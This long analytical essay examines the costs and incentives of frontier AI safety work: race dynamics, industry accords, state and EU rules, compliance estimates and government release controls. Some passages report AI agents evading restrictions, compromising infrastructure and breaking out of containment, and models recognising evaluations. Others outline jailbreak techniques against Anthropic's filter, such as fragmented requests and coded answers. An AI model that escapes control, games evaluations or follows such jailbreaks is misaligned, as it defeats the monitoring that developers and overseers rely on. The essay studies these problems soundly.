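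The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival releases a model without them is sound for some misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, a filter on a second model of equal ability prevents less harm. The argument fails for models that act outside their authority. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break into another company's systems, so relaxing the controls on them would add a separate danger.

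Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the industry moved, and the world could be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company did promise to publish regular reports on risk and plans for improving safety.

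Gan's race model supports part of Anthropic's argument, because a company that slows down alone gets only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. But that is still a fall from 75% to 57%, and the rivals also slow down somewhat. Anthropic's strongest claim holds only if a pause makes matters worse. That could happen if the company that paused had been making the whole industry safer, for example through its research or its influence on regulation. Neither model includes such effects.

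A promise to act safely only if rivals do can still encourage safety. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tended to copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, but when it was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. Conditional promises therefore work better when companies expect to suffer from their own accidents. They also require each company to see what the others are doing. The simulated players saw every move their opponents made, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe most of each other's safety work.

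In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals carried on, contrary to the simple race argument. One explanation, which fits the two-firm example, is that OpenAI knew after the Hugging Face break-in that it would take most of the blame for another accident, which raised its own expected loss. The break-in may also have made the danger look greater.

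### Calls to slow down together

If each company would slow down provided the others did too, the obvious remedy is an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety is no longer enough and that the industry must improve its models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom".

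Staff were putting pressure on the companies as well. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety days before the essay, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, gives talks to current employees of AI companies. He told Axios that they keep debating whether they should stop (Mills, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

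On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was much weaker than a slowdown. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

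Gan applied the race model to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. A voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, since each company would profit by breaking it. In the two-firm example, a firm earns an extra $1 billion by cutting safety while its rival keeps to the agreement.

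The sums at stake in the real market are far larger. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Investors will expect a return on that money, which gives every company a reason to release better models than its competitors. Amodei seems to accept that goodwill is not enough. The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

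### Do such calls protect the leaders?

Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's wish to slow the AI race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. The company was preparing to list its shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf objects above all to letting the industry regulate itself.

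The economic models give this criticism some support. A speed limit that every company obeys also keeps them in the same order, so whoever leads when it starts is likely to stay ahead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that fewer firms can mean less risk also suits the largest firms. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff without counting the interests of customers, who may have to wait longer for better models. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product would normally concern competition authorities, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust questions.

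Smaller developers have already complained about being left out. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were secret. A company can't easily prepare for requirements that only its larger competitors have seen.

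But a commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong. In the two-firm example, an agreement raises each firm's expected earnings from $1 billion to $5 billion and removes a 40% risk of an accident. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited, because firms may want relief from the pressure to sacrifice safety. The motive matters more when judging the details of the rules, which can favor some firms over others. A limit on the computing power a company may use for capability research would restrict the largest developers most. A fixed audit cost would be a minor expense for them but a serious obstacle for a small competitor.

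## What do legal requirements add?

Several governments have written rules for frontier developers. The largest companies were publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any of these rules took effect, so for them the rules add only the cost of meeting further requirements. US state laws add mostly paperwork. The federal government's interventions in June 2026 cost developers far more, because they kept finished models from customers.

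| Rule | Start | Main additions to voluntary practice | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Regular risk summaries for the state, incident deadlines, a reporting channel for staff | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registration, a share of the state's costs, faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
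| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Outside evaluation of most new models, more kinds of risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious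 incidents.

Most of what the two laws require was already normal practice. Neither law prescribes particular tests, and a developer can put the transparency report in its system card. Supporters of SB 53 called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

The new work is administrative. California requires a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. It allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. California also requires an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns. In New York, large developers must register, disclose their main owners and help pay for the office that oversees them. If this work takes three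 full-time staff at $30,000 a month each, the rate assumed earlier for testers, it costs about $1.1 million a year.

That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold but 11% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, which is why the revenue threshold matters. The exemption is only partial, because a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

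Under SB 53, California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, whereas a company that broke a voluntary promise mainly risked its reputation. The developer may still rewrite the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A careful company that makes detailed commitments can therefore be fined for more kinds of breach than a rival that makes vague ones, so it may be tempted to promise less.

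### Audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents but may require that they stay on its premises. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

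The Illinois law's other duties resemble those in California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) therefore advises companies that already comply with those states' laws to expect no significant new spending before 2028.

Nobody has published a price for these audits. If four auditors worked 500 hours each at an assumed $300 an hour, the fee would be $600,000. Anthropic earned that much in less than five minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The first audits may cost more because few firms qualify. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety specialists may lack audit experience or independence. Even a $6 million fee would be 1.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. The audit shouldn't delay a launch, because it examines a year of the company's conduct and isn't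 a condition for releasing any particular model.

Companies may still dislike audits for other reasons, such as the risk to trade secrets. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside checks but dropped the proposals amid industry opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### The EU Code of Practice

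The Code adds more safety work than any of the state laws. It covers models trained with as little as 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and addresses additional risks, such as large-scale manipulation. Developers must arrange outside evaluations unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. The Code also contains the norm of 20 business days for testing.

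Developers must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that it complies, as *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* explains. The EU has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*. Chambers and Partners' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* gives the maximum fines.

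A developer that already meets one set of rules spends less to comply with the next. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework to cover both SB 53 and the EU Code, drawing on procedures it already had. The company said some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required.

The Code adds more cost for companies that have done less safety work. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism. A company starting from nothing might need much of the $6.25 million testing campaign described earlier. That would be new spending for the company, though not a cost of regulation if the baseline is what leading developers already do.

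### Published estimates of compliance costs

The most relevant estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. It covered the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules, the strictest then under discussion, and counted only work that developers were not already doing. For example, it assumed that each model would require five additional staff for at least three months, paid San Francisco salaries.

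| Cost per model | Model trained with 10²⁴ calculations | Model trained with 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total compliance cost** | **€824,000** | **€1,414,000** |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of all spending | 1.34% | 0.07% |

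The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for later models. If a company counted only €100 million of spending on its largest model, compliance would add 1.4%, which is still small but 20 times the published share.

The external evaluation figure is the closest published guide to the price of an audit, though it covers testing a model rather than checking a company's conduct. The Future Society based it on conversations with experts and on comparable industries, because nonprofits and academics were doing most such evaluations and there was no real market price. The organisation also favoured stricter rules, and the EU later adopted different ones. The largest cost missing from the compliance estimate is delay. By the low estimate given earlier, one day's delay costs a company of Anthropic's size at least $9 million,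 several times the estimated total cost of compliance.

Official estimates are even less direct. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which The Future Society used for its documentation figures, estimated that technical documentation would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000. Both figures are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than frontier models.

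California's official analysis of SB 53 estimates only the state's costs. The state Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. New York and Illinois pass their administrative costs on to large developers. If New York's office also cost $2 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year.

### Three chatbots as compliance officers

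Rinehart (2025) used another method, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to follow three rules. Rinehart wrote the paper, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

| Rule | Official estimate for the first year, in hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
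|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Up to 360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Proposed federal reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials had. That holds for later years, when even ChatGPT's estimates were mostly above the official ones, but its first-year estimates were often lower. For the federal rule, the only one aimed at developers of advanced AI, Claude's estimate was more than three times the official figure, while Grok's was 14% higher.

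The exercise is weak evidence because nobody checked the answers against the hours that real companies had worked. A chatbot asked to play a compliance officer may repeat business complaints from its training data, or list every possible task. The three models may also share these tendencies, so their agreement is little extra evidence. A better test would be to have them estimate the costs of older rules, for which the actual costs are known. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and presents them as a gut check.

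The federal figure is also uncertain. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to affect at most 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule affected only five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours, close to Claude's estimate.

Two of the three protected consumers' privacy, and the third would have required companies to send the government quarterly reports. None was a frontier safety law. Even Claude's 1,140 hours would cost only about $115,000 at the $101 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers.

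### Thirty days of government access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

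The order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But within a month, the government had restricted models from two companies.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning that the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Customers got the model back on 1 July, after 19 days without it. Selected US organisations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier.

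Anthropic's revenue averaged about $126 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models would have added 5% to that, as assumed earlier for a delayed model, losing them for 19 days cost about $120 million in revenue. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power, so some costs will continue.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to offer it first to a short list of partners, with the government approving each customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026), and the public got it on 9 July (Techopedia, *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*).

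Those 13 days cost an estimated $48 million to $157 million, based on the methods used earlier for a late release. OpenAI would get something useful for part of that cost, since it was also using the preview to find harmless requests that its safeguards blocked. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases".

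### Why an unpredictable wait costs more

A company can plan around a fixed wait by starting the review while it finishes other work. If the review takes *W* days and the company has *B* days of other preparation left when it starts, the launch delay is

*D* = max(0, *W* − *B*)

Suppose *B* is 30. A review that always takes 30 days causes no delay. If the review instead takes either 10 or 50 days, with equal probability, the average is still 30. But a 10-day review doesn't let the company launch sooner, because it won't be ready until day 30, and a 50-day review delays the launch by 20 days. The average delay is therefore 10 days, which costs $90 million at $9 million a day.

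The company could protect itself by submitting the model 20 days sooner, but reviewers would then have to work with an earlier checkpoint. If it waits, it may have to pay for idle servers during a long review.

When the government withdraws a model after release, *B* is zero and every day of the withdrawal counts toward the cost. Customers also lose a product they have begun to rely on. A legal start-up sued the government, claiming that losing Fable had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, and the National Security Agency had to stop testing Mythos partway through, according to Tech Brew. A review before launch could have avoided much of this disruption, even if it had found the same problem.

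Secret criteria add to the uncertainty because a company can't build the right safeguards in advance without knowing what the government will object to. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June intervention arbitrary and suggests that the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of Claude played a part. If companies believe politics affects the government's decisions, better safety work will do less to reassure them about their next launch.

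### Foreign rivals

*From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that federal limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones win customers abroad. This objection has little force against the state laws, because a company that spends billions of dollars on models won't lose its lead by spending a few million on reports and audits.

The state laws can also apply to foreign companies. New York's law covers models deployed or operated in the state, and California's isn't limited to companies based there. The laws would be harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights and has no American office or assets.

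Delays are more serious. Thirteen days is about a third of the lead that Barclays expects a top model to have over Western rivals. If every American developer waited equally long, they would stay in the same order, but all of them would lose time to Chinese competitors. A 30-day review that ran alongside other preparation would delay them little, if at all. The controls on Fable hurt foreign sales more directly, because they were meant to keep foreigners from using the model.

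Supporters of regulation reply that a rule binding every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of caution. This works only if breaking the rule costs a firm more than it gains. In the two-firm example, a firm earned an extra $1 billion by cutting safety while its rival did not. A $3 million fine in New York would hardly affect that choice, though the state can also ask a court to order a company to stop. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of a year's revenue, would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. That would be enough to remove the gain if regulators caught and fully punished at least half of all violations.

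The rule also has to require the same safety work from every company. The state laws mainly hold each company to its own framework, so a company can comply by promising little, while a rival with stronger safeguards still bears the extra cost. The EU Code comes closer to a common minimum because it requires evaluations regardless of what a company promises in its own framework. But Meta, a large competitor, has refused to sign the Code and can propose its own way of meeting the law.

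## Is the difficulty real, or a matter of inexperience?

Whether a legal minimum would burden developers for long depends on why safety work is expensive now. Companies have been testing models for catastrophic risks for only a few years, and people who are new to a job often waste time and money. But safety work may also be the kind of work that stays expensive even when people have experience.

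The cost may be inherent, because a given level of safety takes a certain amount of work and practice does little to reduce it. It may reflect inexperience, in which case it will fall as developers learn. Or each measure may get cheaper while the total cost rises, because more capable models need new and harder measures. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| | Inherent cost | Inexperience | Moving target |
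|---|---|---|---|
| Price of repeating the same measure to the same standard | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
| Newcomers compared with experienced developers | Pay about the same | Pay more | Pay more for established measures, about the same for new ones |
| Total cost per model | Stays high | Falls | Rises |

Different explanations may be right for different measures.

### The learning curve

A learning curve expresses the inexperience explanation in numbers. It assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time experience doubles. If the first attempt costs *C*₁ and each doubling cuts the cost by a share *r*, attempt number *n* costs

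*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × (1 − *r*)^(log₂ *n*)

Suppose a test costs $1 million the first time and *r* is 20%. The second run costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. A newcomer pays almost twice as much for its first run as a rival pays for its eighth. The savings also slow down, since the rival needs eight more runs to bring its cost down to $410,000.

The total cost per model can rise even while developers learn at this rate, if newer models need more measures. Suppose the first model needs one measure and each later model needs one more than the last. Each measure costs $1 million the first time it is used, then follows the same curve. The fourth model needs four measures, which cost $1 million, $800,000, $702,000 and $640,000, or $3.1 million in all. If the developer can retire all but the two newest measures, it pays $1.8 million for every model after the first. The total therefore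 also depends on how soon developers can drop old measures.

Anthropic's weapons filter is the best-documented case of a safeguard getting cheaper. If the previous generation's computing cost is 100, the next three versions cost 150, 27.8 and 3.5. These four numbers can't establish a learning curve, because the result depends on what counts as experience:

| Measure of experience | Growth from the previous generation to the newest version | Implied fall in cost per doubling |
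|---|---|---|
| Versions built | 1 to 4 | 81% |
| Total red-teaming attempts | 695,000 to 1.69 million | 93% |
| Requests filtered | Thousandfold (assumed) | 29% |

The cost also rose by half at one step, which doesn't fit a smooth curve. Much of the later saving came from a new design, the probe, which cut the cost eightfold. Some came from replacing the underlying model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic would have improved Haiku even if it had never built a filter. Companies are also more likely to publish a success than a safeguard that stayed expensive. A convincing curve would need many more data points from several companies that all measured cost and experience the same way.

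### What has become cheaper

Even without a curve, the filter's history suggests that its original cost wasn't inherent. The computing cost fell by about 97% with no sign that the filter became easier to beat. Cunningham and colleagues also found that classifiers they had trained to read requests could judge whole exchanges, so they didn't need a new training method for that step.

Testers have also learned to save computing, but mostly on the simplest tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computing needed for a large collection of written questions by a factor of 100 to 200, while keeping models in nearly the same order, by giving every model a short test and testing only the best performers further. For agent tasks, the best general method saves a factor of 2 to 3.5, so the $40,000 agent leaderboard would still cost at least $11,000.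 No general method saves anything on tests that require training an AI system from scratch.

Even the saving on agent tests may not carry over to tests for dangerous abilities. The method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. That works for ranking models, but safety testers are often most interested in tasks that no model has solved yet, because a first success is a warning that models may be gaining a dangerous ability.

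Testers have also made mistakes that practice should correct. In the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The leaderboard's team removed one agent set-up in December 2025 after finding that it leaked test data, and later paused new evaluations to work on reliability. On two benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. Fixing such problems costs money now but should make later tests cheaper to interpret.

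Another avoidable expense is paying for the same result several times. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same benchmark on the same model because none can reuse the others' detailed records. The EvalEval Coalition has created a shared format for such records. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. Sharing is harder for dangerous-capability evaluations, since a full record of a successful attack could help an attacker. But a developer and a few trusted testers could exchange records privately.

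The short, capped access that outside testers get to models is an organisational problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that even expensive benchmarks were partly a consequence of voluntary access. Better contracts or legal rights of access could solve much of this. Practice alone may not, since METR's time with OpenAI's models grew for a year and then shrank.

### Experienced developers and late adopters

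If inexperience explains the cost, companies that started safety testing later should pay more for the same work. The public record shows roughly how much testing companies do, but not what they pay for it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 review, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported substantive testing for the most serious dangers, while xAI, Meta and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, did not.

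Inexperience could explain that gap, but so could the simpler possibility that the four companies gave the work lower priority. Meta had been building large models for years, so it had engineers who could run a test. A company that does little testing may never find out whether testing would have been expensive.

Late adopters can also copy earlier work, which the simple learning curve leaves out. Anthropic built an expensive filter before it found a cheap one, and then published the method. A company that starts today can skip the expensive version and may spend less than Anthropic did. Newcomers will probably spend more only on what they can't read about or hire, such as confidential threat models, records of past attacks, and staff who have learned which surprising results are worth checking.

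Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how hard a fair comparison would be. Moonshot has not said what it cost to reduce the model's hacking skill, and because the model is open-weight, the company couldn't have relied on a filter like Anthropic's. Even if both companies published full accounts, a difference in spending might reflect the choice of safeguard, local wages or the level of protection rather than experience.

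### Tests that practice can't speed up much

Some tests take a fixed amount of time because of what they measure. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, volunteers worked with living cells, which grow at their own pace. An experienced team could recruit faster and reuse its protocols and training materials, but it would still need as many volunteers, because the number depends on the size of the effect and the confidence required.

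Tests of a model's ability to do AI research also have a minimum duration, because the model has to train other models during them. METR's RE-Bench allows up to eight hours for each of seven research tasks, and MLE-Bench allows 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. But the unavoidable expense and delay can still be small. The EvalEval survey puts the cost of one pass at $140 to $840 for RE-Bench and about $5,500 for MLE-Bench, and a tester with 75 chips could run all the MLE-Bench competitions in a day.

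The largest inherent cost comes from the standard of proof. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which drug researchers use for rare side effects. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, applies it to AI misuse. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model, testers would need about 3,000 groups to try and fail. At $1 million per group, that would cost $3 billion, or 480 times the $6.25 million campaign estimated earlier.

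No developer tests on that scale, and the essay's numbers are only illustrative. Automated attackers could replace many of the human groups, though they might all overlook the same weakness. Still, the calculation shows why people with different standards of proof can disagree about whether safety testing is cheap or ruinously expensive. Each attempt costs less with practice, but testers need just as many attempts unless they find a better kind of evidence.

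### Tests and safeguards that wear out

Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". When every model scores 95%, Karbasi said, companies may be training on the test. Cisco built its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. The UK AI Security Institute worked for five months on its hardest simulated network, and two models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it.

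Another problem, Chan told Axios, is that models increasingly notice when someone is evaluating them. Apollo Research later encountered this with GPT-6 Astra. More realistic tests might help, but they cost more to build, and a better model may recognise those too.

These difficulties seem to come from testing increasingly capable models rather than from anything inherent in testing. A tester still examining the models of 2023 could use the old question sets, and those models would show far fewer signs of recognizing a test.

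Attackers also adapt. After Anthropic built its first filter, red-teamers learned to scatter a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces across a long text and have Claude reassemble it. They also had Claude answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. In tests of that filter, red-teamers found four attacks that worked on all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own count. Against its replacement, they found one, which took 100 hours. Anthropic would have had to replace the first filter even if it had cost nothing to run.

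### What people who do the work report

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in unusually specific terms what the company found harder and easier than expected. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already been through the company's existing evaluations, but it behaved badly in ways those tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access.

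Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying to get around it and sometimes succeeded through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, so the company had to build a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it.

Other parts of the repair went well. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, and models that did better on these tests also behaved better in real use. It also found that the model was forgetting its instructions during long sessions, and training it to remember them made it follow them for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and engineers have since reduced unnecessary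 interruptions.

This episode is evidence for two of the explanations. OpenAI needed a new kind of monitor because the model had become more persistent, which fits the explanation that the problem changes as models do. The monitor then interrupted less as engineers tuned it, which suggests that inexperience also played a part. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so it expects to keep finding such gaps.

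The evidence is limited because OpenAI assessed its own fix and published no costs. Its post is dated 20 July 2026, the day the company shut down its container service after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The compromise doesn't contradict the post, which described safeguards for one model's internal use. But learning to control a model in one setting evidently didn't protect the company in others.

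By August, OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023, when the risks were still theoretical, The Next Web reported. Experience hadn't led developers to agree on what safety required. While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

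Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that none solves the basic problem of containing something much smarter than its guards. If that is right, containment will not become easier with experience in the usual way, because each new model is better at escaping as well as more useful. OpenAI's September pause is a small example of this. The company's agents broke out of hardened systems it had built to hold them.

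### How well regulators have forecast costs

People who expect AI safety to get cheaper often point to environmental rules that companies said would ruin them but that turned out to be affordable. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known study of past regulatory costs. It compares regulators' forecasts with later estimates of the actual cost for 28 rules, mostly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

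Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only three. The other 11 forecasts were about right. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study, explains that this generally meant within 25%.

This supports the inexperience explanation less than it seems to, because much of the error had nothing to do with learning. The total cost of a rule is the cost per factory, or per ton of pollution, times the number of factories or tons. The two American agencies often forecast the unit cost accurately, and when they were wrong, their forecasts were too high about as often as too low. The totals were wrong mainly because regulators misjudged the quantity. Sometimes factories were already cleaner than the regulators thought, and sometimes companies didn't fully comply, which reduced the rule's benefits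 as well as its cost.

Forecasts for AI could go wrong in the same way. Even if The Future Society has correctly estimated the compliance cost per model, a company's total cost also depends on how many models it releases and how seriously it takes the rules.

Unit costs were lower than expected under rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Before the United States introduced permits for sulphur dioxide, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 a permit cost about $150. Harrington and colleagues credit much of the difference under such rules to unexpected innovation. AI companies may find similar savings if regulators require a level of protection and let each company choose how to reach it.

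Later reviews give a less one-sided picture. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises several of them:

| Review | Cases | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (2000) | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| US Office of Management and Budget (2005) | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules (2006) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
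| European Union rules (2006) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The samples overlap, because the American budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Industry's forecasts were worse than regulators'. In a 1997 review of 12 rules, they were too high for all 12 and more than double the later figure for 11. Harrington and colleagues point out that some of those later figures were also forecasts, but companies fighting a rule have a reason to exaggerate.

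Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that even a long list of overestimates needn't mean forecasters are biased. Suppose three rules cost $60 million each and a fourth costs $220 million. The average is $100 million, so a forecaster who predicts $100 million each time is right on average but too high in three cases out of four. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule with a $100 million forecast is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is again right on average, but the two ratios, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33.

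Simpson then tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes by a method that avoids both problems, and found no statistically significant bias. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Simpson mainly complains that the forecasts were inaccurate in both directions and that careful studies were scarce. EPA reached a similar view after reviewing four of its own rules, which it considered too few to support broad conclusions.

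Costs are difficult to forecast because the methods can change. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied by substantially different methods from those the agency had expected. Similarly, a forecast made in early 2025 from the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's original filter would have been correct for that method but not for the one that replaced it. Barclays' estimate of $76 billion for monitoring in 2028 could be wrong for the same reason, since it projects two years ahead from OpenAI's first version.

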